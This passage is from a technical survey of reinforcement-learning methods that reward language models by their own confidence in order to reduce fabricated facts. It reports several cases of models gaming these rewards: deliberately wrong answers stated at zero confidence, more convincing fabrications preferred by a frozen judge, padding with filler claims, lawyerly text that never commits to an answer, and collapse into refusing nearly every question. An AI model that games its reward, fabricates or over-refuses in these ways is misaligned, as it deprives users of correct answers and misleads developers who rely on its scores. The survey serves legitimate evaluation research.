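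The first stage raised precision by 10.6 points and lowered recall by 6.4. The second recovered more than half of the lost recall but lowered precision by about one point. On biographies, precision rose from 31% to 44% after both stages, so most of the claims were still unsupported. Luo and colleagues' training without documents raised F1 on biographies from 39.9% to 49.6%, while giving the untrained model retrieved documents raised it to 84.4%.

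The recall figures may understate the loss of true claims, because an answer with more true claims than full recall requires can lose the extra ones without lowering its score. Qwen3-8B's answers became 63% shorter, while measured recall fell by less than three points. If the answers contained as many claims per word as before, the number of supported claims would have fallen by more than half. Some of the removed text was probably padding, so the actual loss may be smaller.

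An experiment with Qwen3-14B tested whether the labels contribute anything beyond the rewritten answers. The model's average F1 was 67.5% before training. Training on labelled reasoning with the original answers raised it to 68.0%, training on rewritten answers without labels raised it to 69.7%, and the full first stage raised it to 73.1%. The model also acts on the labels. When the researchers switched labels from unreliable to reliable during generation, the answers grew longer, and the opposite switch made them shorter.

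Readers don't have to interpret scores, but they also can't learn that the model had a possible date in mind. This method relies on outside help for training more than the others described here do, since it uses web searches for the labels and a much stronger model to rewrite the answers.

### Replacing a detail with a vaguer one

If one claim implies another, the second is at least as likely to be true. Anyone born in 1953 was born in the 1950s, so the decade is the safer claim. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, turn this into a procedure called Selective Abstraction, which needs no training:

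1. The model writes an answer, splits it into atomic claims and states its confidence in each, from 0 to 100.
2. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of increasingly general versions. A date might go from "March 3, 1920" to "March 1920", "1920", "1920s" and "20th century".
3. It scores each version and keeps the most specific one above the threshold. If none qualifies, it drops the claim.
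4. It combines the remaining claims into a new answer.

The researchers inspected 582 of these generalizing steps by hand and found that 96% were valid, meaning that the new version was vaguer than the previous one and followed from it.

Comparing this with deletion requires a measure of how much information a vague claim retains. Goren and colleagues base theirs on how far a claim narrows down the possibilities:

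information = 1 − log(number of things that fit the claim) / log(number of things of that kind)

Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. By this count, "born in London" carries 0.39 units of information and "born in England" 0.28, so the vaguer claim keeps about 70% of the information. The database is incomplete, and these figures are rough. On 500 claims, the information estimates differed by 0.135 on average from those of an AI annotator that could search the web.

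The researchers varied the threshold and plotted the share of unsupported claims against the information retained. For all five models and on both tests, softening doubtful claims gave a smaller area under this curve than deleting them, which means fewer errors for the same amount of information. On average, the area was 21% smaller on biographies (36% for GPT-5.2) and 13% smaller on LongFact. Simply asking the model to revise each doubtful claim worked almost as well. The area was only 7% to 8% smaller on average with the full procedure than with this simpler method, so most of the benefit seems to come from allowing vaguer claims at all.

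In a biography of the film director George Cukor by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, the procedure softened one wrong date but left another. The original gave his birth date as 4 August 1899, and 70% of its claims were unsupported. With a threshold of 75, the date became "the 1890s", which is correct (he was born on 7 July 1899). The unsupported share fell to 38%, and the answer retained 68% of its information. But the new version still said that Cukor died on 11 August 1993, ten years too late, because the model's confidence in that date was high. With a threshold of 98, the biography ended with "at the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult". The unsupported share fell to 17%, but the answer retained only 18% of its information.

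The procedure depends entirely on the model's confidence. In a comparison on gpt-oss-120b, stated confidence did best, with an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.35 for P(True). Gekhman and colleagues found the reverse on smaller models. Softening also requires the model's guesses to have something true in common. Two of DeepSeek-V3's three guesses for Adam Kalai's birthday fall near the middle of the year, but his birthday is in autumn, so "around midyear" would still be false.

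In the paper's evaluation, human and AI judges generally preferred the softened answers to the originals, though the strength of the preference varied by model. The procedure takes extra computation for every answer, and the total delay is similar to having the model reason for longer. A developer needs outside labels, in the form of a set of checked claims, only to choose a threshold that meets a particular error rate.

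Training a model to soften its own claims would need a different reward from the averages described earlier, because those averages rise whenever the model makes a claim vaguer, even a true one. For example, a confidence judge might score "born in 1955" at 0.7 and "born in the 1950s" at 0.98. Summing the scores and subtracting a fixed penalty for each claim has the same problem. KLCF's checklist would favor the exact year only if the year was on it and the matching model didn't treat the decade as equivalent.

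A developer could instead multiply each claim's score by its information. With the figures above and calibrated scores, "London" would then earn a higher reward than "England" only if it was at least 70% as likely to be true. None of these four methods trains a model with such a reward.

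## How training on self-judged confidence goes wrong

A confidence reward works only while more accurate claims get higher scores. Training can break that link, and the reward usually keeps rising afterwards. The signs a developer would notice depend on whether the problem comes from the judge, the reward formula or the writing style that scores well.

### A judge that changes with the policy

The policy can act as its own judge throughout training. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, proposed a method of this kind called Intuitor, which Li and colleagues later used as a baseline for KLCF. Its only reward is *self-certainty*, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from being equal. For an answer of *n* tokens and a vocabulary of *V* tokens,

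self-certainty = −(1 / (*n* × *V*)) × sum of log(*V* × *p*)

where the sum covers the probability *p* of every token in the vocabulary at every position in the answer. If all tokens are equally likely, the result is 0. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08.

The formula averages over all tokens and doesn't single out those that state claims. Most tokens in a biography are grammatical words or parts of stock phrases, so uncertainty about one birth date hardly changes the average.

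Training on self-judged confidence worked well at first. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 competition mathematics problems without using the answers. Accuracy on a test of similar problems rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, close to the 63.6% reached by GRPO training with the correct answers. On a programming test, accuracy rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the GRPO-trained model scored 8.5%.

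He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such gains, and for why they don't last, in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a match with a known answer.) They argue that all rewards based on a model's own certainty, or on agreement among its answers, *sharpen* the model, meaning they strengthen its existing preferences.

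The clearest case is majority voting, where the model answers a question several times and the most common answer earns a reward of 1. In an idealized version of the training, each round multiplies the odds of that answer by a constant. Suppose a model wrongly gives Adam Kalai's birthday as 3 July in 40% of its attempts, more often than any other date, and each round doubles the odds. The share rises to 57%, 73%, 84% and then 91%, and eventually the model always says 3 July. Because the reward depends only on which answer is most common, the same process would have made the model reliably correct if 3 July had been the right date.

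He and colleagues also trained a small Qwen3 model separately on each of 25 math problems. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model already favored, whether it was right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

### Rising scores and falling accuracy

On a larger set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, He and colleagues compared majority voting with four rewards based on certainty. Majority voting initially matched or beat training on the correct answers, but accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. They varied four training settings, including the number of sampled answers, and nearly every combination eventually led to a decline. The most stable combination they found collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

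The rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | What it measures | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Agreement with the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Average distance from equal probabilities | Slow decline |
| Probability | Product of the probabilities of all the tokens written | Very short answers |
| Entropy (two versions) | Average certainty per token | Repetitive text |

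The last two failures follow from the formulas for confidence. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for a 10-token answer but only 0.00003 for a 100-token answer, so using the product as a reward favors short answers. Averaging over tokens removes that incentive but favors repetition. Once a model has written the same phrase several times, it gives the next repetition a probability close to 1, which raises the average.

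*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same decline with Intuitor on three small models. In two of them, self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on held-out mathematics problems fell to zero.

A further experiment ranked the tokens in each answer by certainty and rewarded only one part of the ranking. Rewarding the most certain tenth gave fast early gains but a large decline later, while rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the improvement. If factual text behaves similarly, averaging certainty over all tokens is a poor choice of reward, because an invented date would occupy only a few of the uncertain tokens.

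Their own method, SIF, rewards an answer only if it is more certain than most of the others at several points in the ranking. Across 12 tests, its three final models averaged 26.2%, 39.2% and 45.3%, while Intuitor's best checkpoints averaged 24.9%, 34.5% and 43.5%. Two of the final models were still slightly worse than SIF's own best checkpoints, so SIF seems to slow the decline more than prevent it.

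The signs of this failure are a rising reward, falling accuracy, and much shorter or more repetitive answers. The variety of the model's output also drops quickly, though He and colleagues found that this alone doesn't predict whether training will fail. How soon training fails depends heavily on the starting model. With majority voting, the rewarded answers of the Llama-3.1-8B base model were almost all wrong by step 40, and those of the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model by step 200. A Qwen model of the same size, already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, stayed above 80% correct throughout.

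### Whether the same happens with facts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and from models with at most 8 billion parameters. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems where its majority answer was almost always wrong, and it still improved on two other mathematics tests, perhaps because it learned generally useful habits of reasoning or formatting. Sharpening may help less with facts, because a model that becomes surer of a false birthday for Kalai learns nothing useful about other people's birthdays.

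Stability also depended on the number of problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems remained stable over 600 training steps, but runs with 512 or more collapsed. The small runs changed the model less, which may be why they did less damage. KLCF trains on about 13,000 questions, so a certainty reward at that scale would have little protection against collapse.

The collapse into short or repetitive text comes from the formulas, so it should be possible on any subject. But it did not happen when Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with Intuitor on factual questions. Precision rose a little and recall hardly changed. The only sign of trouble was that GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to the original's just 42% of the time on both LongFact and Factory. A longer run with a weaker penalty could still have collapsed, because this one lasted only about 400 steps and its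 penalty for moving away from the starting model had a coefficient of 0.05, ten times the one Zhao and colleagues used.

A judge that changes with the policy can still work. He and colleagues also tried a reward closer to P(True) on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote a solution and was rewarded according to its own verdict on whether the solution was correct. The verdicts became less accurate until around step 200, when the policy was exploiting the judge, but their accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. The model can check a Countdown solution with a short calculation, so its verdict has a basis other than its preference for its own answer, but no calculation can verify a fact such as Kalai's date of birth.

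### A frozen judge and the answers it overrates

KLCF trains its judge before reinforcement learning and then freezes it. The same claim gets the same score throughout training, so the judge can't become more confident along with the policy. The policy can still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* reports an experiment in which a frozen copy of the starting model computed the self-certainty reward. After about 100 steps, the policy learned to raise its average certainty by adding problems it had already solved to its answers, and its accuracy collapsed. Intuitor normally computes self-certainty with the current policy, and that version did not fail in this way during the same experiment. Zhao and colleagues saw this as an advantage of using a judge that changes with the policy, but the later results suggest that such a judge mainly replaces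 one failure with another.

KLCF's judge is less vulnerable to this trick because it scores claims separately and the checklist rewards relevant ones. But it still makes mistakes, and training can select for them. Suppose two 30-claim biographies each contain one false claim and are otherwise equal. The judge gives the false claim 0.2 in the first biography and 0.9 in the second. The second biography's average is higher by 0.7/30, or about 0.02, so training favors the more convincing fabrication. Over many updates, obvious fabrications should become rarer, and those the judge can't detect should make up a growing share of the errors.

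The clearest sign of this would be the judge's average score rising on a fixed set of questions while externally measured precision on the same questions stayed flat or fell. Li and colleagues report the judge's scores on training questions but external precision on test questions, so their results don't allow this comparison. The truthfulness reward rose from about 0.85 to 0.95 during training, while precision on LongFact rose only from 0.685 to 0.704.

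That contrast looks worse than it is. On LongWiki, precision rose by 0.12, slightly more than the judge's average, and the share of supported claims on the FActScore test rose by 14 percentage points. The starting points also differ, since the base model saw ten worked examples during testing and wrote long answers, while the training curve begins with answers of about 100 tokens. On LongFact, precision held steady even though the trained model stated at least ten more supported facts per answer.

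The gap between the final values of 0.95 and 0.704 doesn't measure over-optimization either, because the two figures come from different questions and the outside check counts a true claim as unsupported if the evidence doesn't mention it. KLCF's other training curves are reassuring. Answer length leveled off at around 700 tokens, and output variety leveled off after an early drop. The policy's probabilities also stayed close to the base model's by the usual measure.

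### False beliefs that the judge shares

A judge built from the base model can also inherit its false beliefs. Large models usually reject the popular belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, because so much text debunks it. But if a smaller base model accepts it, a judge built from that model and used without outside labels could accept it too.

The policy has written nine claims about the wall, with an average score of 0.90. If it adds the false claim that the wall is visible from the Moon and the judge gives that claim 0.96, the average rises by 0.006. If it instead adds the correction, that the wall is not visible from the Moon, and the judge gives that 0.20, the average falls by 0.07. Training will therefore make the false claim more common and the correction rarer.

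Li and colleagues rely on the judge's Wikipedia labels to correct some of these beliefs. If the base model repeated the Moon claim during data preparation and the labeling model found the right article, the claim would become a negative example. If its score then fell to 0.10, adding the claim would lower the average by 0.08.

This works only for errors that come up during preparation, or for errors similar enough that the judge can generalize to them. The 14B base model produced only about two refuted claims per question, so many of its false beliefs probably never came up. Although the judge trained by Zhang, Peng and colleagues also learned from outside labels, it was only slightly better than chance on popular misconceptions. If the outside check wrongly marks a misconception as supported, the claim can enter the checklist, and the recall reward then encourages the policy to state it.

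A shared false belief can be detected only when an outside source contradicts the claim. Confident errors are common even when no well-known misconception is involved. In the experiments that led to CalibraRL, Zhang and colleagues found many wrong answers with confidence above 0.8, and an average gap of 32 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Their model worked from retrieved passages, so it may have made some of these errors by misreading a passage.

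### When a wrong answer at zero confidence pays

Some methods train the policy to answer a question and state its confidence *c* in the answer, from 0 to 1. A common starting point is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers can subtract *k* times this score from a reward for being right:

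right answer: 1 − *k* × (1 − *c*)²

wrong answer: −*k* × *c*²

Suppose the policy has a probability *p* of being right and reports it honestly, so that *c* = *p*. Its average reward is

*p* × [1 − *k*(1 − *p*)²] − (1 − *p*) × *k* × *p*² = *p* − *k* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

The policy could instead give an answer that is certainly wrong, such as 31 February for Kalai's birthday, with a confidence near 0. That earns about 0. An honest attempt is better only if

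*p* > 1 − 1/*k*

With *k* = 1, any chance of being right makes an honest attempt worthwhile. With *k* = 2, the chance has to be above 1/2. If the reward is only the negative Brier score, with nothing for being right, an honest attempt is worse than a deliberate error unless the policy is certain to be right:

| Chance of being right | Honest attempt, *k* = 1 | Honest attempt, *k* = 2 | Honest attempt, Brier score only | Deliberate error |
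|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.24 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.24 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | −0.16 | 0 |

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this *confidence reward hacking*, and they tested whether it happens in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two mathematics sets and on questions that require combining several source texts. In one version of the source-based questions, they removed two sources at random, so that the model sometimes had to rely on memory. These are the shares of correct answers after training:

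| Reward | Sources removed, easy | Sources removed, medium | Sources removed, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| Brier, *k* = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
| Brier, *k* = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

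The logarithmic reward is 1 + ln(*c*) for a right answer and ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, so a deliberate error earns more reward on average than a real attempt whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. As expected, this reward did more damage than the Brier reward with *k* = 2. On the questions with missing sources, the Brier reward with *k* = 2 cut correct answers by 16% on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones, compared with rewarding correctness alone. Some replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

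The formula does not reliably predict when hacking will appear. With *k* = 2, the model kept trying on the hard BigMath problems, although it solved only about a third of them. On DeepMath, it gave up completely, even on the easy problems. Tan and colleagues leave the reason for future work. The DeepMath result may resemble the refusal collapse of models rewarded for saying "I don't know".

Setting *k* = 2 in effect rewards abstention with a threshold of 50%, whether or not the developer intended it to. The policy can get this reward by saying "Unknown", which is harmless, or by stating something false.

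When training on self-judged confidence goes wrong, the model gets fewer answers right, mostly on hard questions, while its stated confidence still matches how often it is right. Average accuracy can hide this drop if the model improves enough on easy questions, so developers need to check accuracy at each level of difficulty.

The fix is to choose a reward that makes honest confidence optimal and, when confidence is near 0, gives a right answer at least as much as a wrong one. With the Brier reward, the right answer gets 1 − *k* and the wrong one 0, so *k* can't be greater than 1. Tan and colleagues prove that a reward meeting both conditions makes trying at least as rewarding as failing on purpose. They also recommend combining smaller logarithmic penalties with limits that keep the stated confidence slightly away from 0 and 1. A logarithmic reward with about a fifth of the original penalty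 showed no sign of hacking.

CalibraRL's reward easily meets the second condition, because at zero confidence a right answer gets 0.5 and a wrong one gets −1. The main part of LoVeC's reward doesn't make it worthwhile to try to be right. A sentence with a 70% chance of being true gets 9.1 on average at its honest confidence score of 7, while a deliberately false sentence with a confidence score of 0 gets 10. In the experiments, however, the accuracy of LoVeC's sentences didn't fall. If a model seldom writes deliberately false sentences, training has few chances to reinforce them. KLCF avoids the problem because the model it trains doesn't state a confidence.

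### Sounding expert without answering

A reward can also favor writing that sounds authoritative but never commits to an answer. In an extreme case, Sahoo and Shenk (2026, *Better Call Reward*) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted only citations, legal jargon and length. The reward included neither confidence nor correctness, so the experiment shows the effect of rewarding a poor proxy for quality and is only indirect evidence about self-assessment.

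On 320 test questions, the share of correct answers fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. The share of replies with the required final line, "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, which accounts for the whole drop in correct answers. The average reply grew from 107 words to 193 and contained about ten times as many citations.

Replies may have lacked an answer because they hit the length limit, not because the model had learned to avoid commitment. They were limited to 256 tokens and averaged about 250 by the second half of training, and the answer had to come last. Among the roughly 35 replies that still gave an answer, 66% were right, compared with 56% before training, but on a smaller test set only one of five was right. These samples are too small to show whether training damaged the model's legal reasoning.

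Sahoo and Shenk suggest asking for the answer first and no longer rewarding length well before a reply reaches the limit. They also suggest rewarding correctness, but a small bonus wouldn't be enough. Under their reward, a bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 and a typical reply late in training scored about 1.0, so the bonus would have to exceed about 2 points for a short correct answer to outscore that reply.

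Their monitoring failed as well. They had designed a score to detect text that merely looked lawyerly, but it depended mostly on length, which the reward was already increasing. After training, nearly every reply scored close to the maximum, so the score no longer helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. A second check, on whether citations had a plausible form, accepted all 12 case names in one set of replies, including *Bowers v. Hardy*, which resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*.

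A confidence judge could encourage similar writing in a different way. A sentence such as "Kalai has made important contributions to the field" is too vague to check. KLCF's claim extractor would probably skip it, so one safe claim surrounded by general praise could still earn a high truthfulness reward. The checklist counters this by rewarding specific facts. If the checklist didn't prevent the problem, the number of checkable claims per hundred words would fall while the judge's average score stayed high.

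## Checking that fabrication fell and knowledge did not

After training on a confidence reward, a model should state fewer false claims and about as many true ones. Precision alone can't show whether it does. Suppose training cuts an average answer from 40 claims to 16:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 20 | 12 |
| False claims | 20 | 4 |
| Precision | 50% | 75% |
| F1@12 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
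| F1@20 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| F1@32 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Precision rises by half, but the reader gets eight fewer facts. Deleting the same number of claims at random would have left eight true and eight false, so the reward helped identify the false ones. F1 can rise or fall, again depending on K. Only the first row shows the loss clearly, and many papers on factuality training leave that row out.

### Evidence that the judge never saw

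A confidence judge learns from an outside checker's verdicts, so a final test that uses the same checker and evidence will count the judge's mistakes as correct. KLCF has this problem. Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with a Wikipedia index from July 2025 both to label the judge's training claims and to check claims in the FActScore test. The LongWiki test has its own knowledge base, but the same Qwen model checks the claims there and on LongFact and Factory.

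If Wikipedia gave the wrong year for Adam Kalai's doctorate, the judge could learn to accept that year, the policy could learn to state it, and the test would mark it as supported. Gaps in Wikipedia can also skew the test. Wikipedia supports every fact on a KLCF checklist, so the recall reward moves the policy towards facts that Wikipedia contains. This can raise the policy's FActScore even if the facts it stops stating were just as true.

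KLCF's precision rose by 14 points on FActScore and 12 on LongWiki, both of which centre on Wikipedia articles, but by only about 5 on Factory and 2 on LongFact. Shared evidence could explain this pattern, but so could other differences between the tests.

In their October 2026 reproduction study, Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against web search results and then against each subject's Wikipedia article to measure how much the evidence source matters. With Wikipedia as the evidence, the untrained model's precision fell from 35% to 14%, and the trained models that wrote full answers lost about as much. The articles supported only about two-fifths of the claims that the web had supported. Two methods that had scored slightly below the untrained model also moved above it.

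Web evidence contains errors, so people should check a sample by hand. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic verdicts. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of the checker's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. If those rates held for the untrained model's biographies, about 17 of its 28 claims per answer were supported, rather than the 12 the checker counted. The human labels are also uncertain. The two researchers agreed on only 78% of the claims, and both thought that 24 of the 300 were not claims.

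A result obtained with one judge may also depend on that judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small Qwen model on medical questions with five different judges, all using the same scoring rubrics. Depending only on the judge, training raised the test score by about 4 points or about 8. KLCF's main experiments use one labelling model, and all the policies come from the Qwen2.5 family.

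KLCF's win rate comes from GPT-4.1, a model from another family. Li and colleagues describe the comparison as a ranking by factuality and comprehensiveness, but in the prompt they print, they ask GPT-4.1 only which answer most people would prefer. The prompt includes no evidence for checking the claims. Model judges also tend to favour long answers, and KLCF's answers became several times longer during training.

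Liu and colleagues saw the effect of that preference when they used model judges as the reward. With four of their judges, average answers grew from about 1,600 characters to between 3,000 and 4,700. For the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a length penalty cut answers by half and the test score rose slightly, so the extra text had evidently added little of value.

### Counting claims and refusals

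*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trains models that reason before answering short questions. The reward depends on whether the final answer is right and on how many facts in the reasoning are supported by Wikipedia. The first version of the paper reported that accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 1.9% to 4.6% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but it left refused questions out of the calculation. Accuracy measured this way is a precision score, which can rise when a model refuses more questions, even if it gives no more correct answers.

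Amatya and colleagues tested the released model on 500 of these questions and found a similar gain:

| | Before KnowRL | After KnowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 51 | 465 |
| Right | 9 | 2 |
| Wrong | 440 | 33 |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 2.0% | 5.7% |

The higher accuracy is based on two right answers out of 35, so the underlying accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. Wrong answers fell by 93%, which is valuable if errors do serious harm, but the model also stopped answering almost all questions.

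The revised *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) counts refusals separately. Its conference abstract reports a 20.3% reduction in wrong answers on SimpleQA. That figure is in percentage points, as wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7% of all questions. The share of right answers stayed at five out of 300.

Ren and colleagues also averaged five answers per question for two models, and these results are less favourable. The shares of right answers below follow from their published figures:

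| Model and test | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Accuracy on answered questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, SimpleQA | 3.2 → 2.8 | 62.5 → 48.3 | 4.9 → 5.5 |
| DeepSeek 7B, Chinese SimpleQA | 6.8 → 2.6 | 60.3 → 28.1 | 10.2 → 8.4 |
| Skywork 7B, SimpleQA | 4.8 → 3.2 | 59.5 → 40.2 | 7.5 → 7.3 |
| Skywork 7B, Chinese SimpleQA | 7.1 → 3.3 | 57.9 → 28.4 | 11.0 → 10.3 |

If a model refused questions at random, its accuracy on the questions it did answer would stay about the same. Accuracy stayed about the same in three of the four rows and fell in the other. KnowRL taught these models to answer less often, but there is little sign that they learned which questions they could answer correctly.

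When Amatya and colleagues trained models with KnowRL themselves, their first four runs collapsed into refusal, with the models refusing 97% to 100% of questions by the last fifth of training. This is unsurprising, because the reward favors refusing unless the model has at least a two-thirds chance of being right. They also found a formatting error that hid part of the reasoning from the fact checker and halved the number of facts it extracted, but fixing the error did not prevent the collapse.

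In the only setup that avoided it, the researchers first trained the model to imitate good answers, then used the paper's learning rate, which is a tenth of the one in the released code. The model refused about 0.2% of questions throughout that run. Its answers earned an average reward of about −0.64, although refusing would have earned +1, so the model had not learned from the reward to prefer answering. It probably refused too rarely for training to reinforce refusal.

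For long answers, developers should report the average numbers of supported and unsupported claims, and how many answers contain no claims. Li and colleagues report capped recall, which gives only a minimum for the average number of supported claims.

### Removing true but irrelevant claims

Claim counts can mislead too, because a model can add true statements that don't answer the question. Amatya and colleagues call these *filler claims*. For each model that wrote at length, including the untrained one, they found filler claims in 178 to 223 of its 490 biographies.

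A model trained with Chen and colleagues' reward was asked to write about a humorist called Shaolin. It wrote that it might have no information about such a person, then described the Shaolin Temple in China. The answer scored 0.84 out of 1 for factuality. This model was trained without the relevance term. In the run that included the term, the reward still rose with the number of filler claims, because relevance can add at most 0.1.

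The researchers had a language model mark each claim as relevant or irrelevant. Counting only relevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact, a set of instructions that ask for factual information. These drops are probably too large, because human annotators agreed with 99% of the model's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one.

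Repetition is a related problem. One biography earned credit twice for stating that its subject was a community leader, because the claim extractor produced two nearly identical sentences. Merging such duplicates would make the count fairer.

KLCF needs this check too, because safe but irrelevant statements can raise its truthfulness reward. VeriScore, which Li and colleagues use on LongFact and Factory, also credits any supported claim, whether or not it is relevant. Some of KLCF's gain in recall could therefore come from irrelevant statements.

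### Questions the model used to get right

Even a stable number of right answers can hide lost knowledge, because new right answers may replace old ones. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, compare each question before and after training. Here is an invented example with 100 questions:

| Before training | Right after | Wrong after | Declined after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 right | 20 | 1 | 9 |
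| 70 wrong | 3 | 22 | 45 |

Accuracy on answered questions rises from 30% to 50%, while right answers fall from 30 to 23. The net loss of seven consists of ten lost answers and three new ones. Yang and colleagues define two scores that separate useful caution from excessive caution:

over-conservativeness = questions once right and now declined / all questions once right

prudence = questions now declined / questions now declined or wrong, counting only those the model did not get right before

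In the example, over-conservativeness is 9/30, or 30%, and prudence is 45/67, or 67%. A model that refused everything would score 100% on both, so developers should report the two together.

If a model answered a question correctly once before training, it may have been a lucky guess, so declining the question afterwards could be the better choice. Asking each question ten times before training helps to separate luck from knowledge. Yang and colleagues use repeated answers to decide which training questions count as known. A model that was right nine times out of ten and now declines has almost certainly become too cautious, but if it was right only once, declining may be what the developer wants.

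The totals show that the released KnowRL model missed at least seven of the nine questions it once got right. They don't show whether it declined those questions or answered them incorrectly.

The same comparison would work for KLCF's long answers. Li and colleagues could sample the base model repeatedly on the test questions, as they did on the training questions. They could then keep the supported facts that appear in most of the answers and count how many the trained model omits. Recall@K can't reveal these losses, because it counts supported facts without tracking which ones.

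### More than one training run

Chance affects which answers a model samples during training, so two runs with identical settings produce different models. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated one stage of training three times from the same starting point. Across the three runs, accuracy on TriviaQA varied more (69.2%, 67.7% and 67.2%) than how well the confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.809 to 0.815).

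The differences can be much larger. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs that differed only in random seed had accuracies up to 7.7 points apart, and the share of replies without the required final answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. A method could appear to cause or prevent refusals only because of the seed. The paper recommends repeating the main run before comparing variants of a method.

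Testing also adds noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each on mathematics problems, without retraining them. The standard deviations of their scores ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points, partly because the tests were so small that one question was worth about 3 points. Sampling several answers per question, as Ren and colleagues did, reduces this noise but doesn't show how a second training run would turn out.

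*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, advises against claiming a two-point gain in accuracy from a single run. By that standard, the two-point rise in LongFact precision for KLCF's 14B model would be weak evidence alone, but precision also rose by 7.5 points for the 7B model and 5.6 for the 32B model. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs, though the gains at all three model sizes partly make up for that. They compare reward weights and the two truthfulness averages only on the 14B model, so small differences in those comparisons are much less certain.

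### Five published methods on one benchmark

Factuality papers usually choose their own models, test questions and graders, which makes their gains hard to compare. Amatya and colleagues first repeated each of their five methods in its original setting, as far as the released materials allowed. None reproduced completely:

- FLAME fine-tunes a model on its own answers and then trains it to prefer the more precise ones. The gain in factual precision held up, but not the claim that it cost no helpfulness. The win rate against ordinary training was 38%, compared with a published 51%. The researchers had to replace the original reward models and the judge, which may explain some of the gap.
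- FactAlign's released model improved on its starting point, but a smaller model that the researchers trained themselves got worse. They had left out the general training data that the original method mixes in.
- KnowRL's reported accuracy gain reproduced, but with the refusals described above.
- Chen and colleagues' method fell well short of its published gains, as described earlier.
- FAITH estimates from repeated answers whether a model knows something, writes the estimate into the prompt and bases part of the reward on it. Precision on questions it marked as known rose by 0.3 points on average, against 1.2 for the comparable published version.

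The researchers then trained all five methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, biographies and Alpaca-Fact. These are the results for 490 biographies, with web search as the evidence:

| Training | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims | F1@20, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
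| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

Every method produced fewer supported claims than the untrained model. FAITH had the highest precision because it answered in a few words. Fine-tuning on short answers had cut its average biography from 274 words to three before reinforcement learning began. Apart from FAITH's precision on relevant claims, the only statistically significant gain on any of the four tests was a 0.017 rise in F1 for Chen and colleagues' method. That gain was no longer significant with K set to 23 instead of 20.

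On 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the untrained model gave 34 right answers and 154 wrong ones and declined the rest. FLAME raised accuracy on answered questions from 18% to 21% but gave two fewer right answers. Chen and colleagues' method gave 52 right answers and 534 wrong ones. FAITH never declined, and gave 49 right answers and 951 wrong ones. Counting only right answers would have ranked these last two methods highest.

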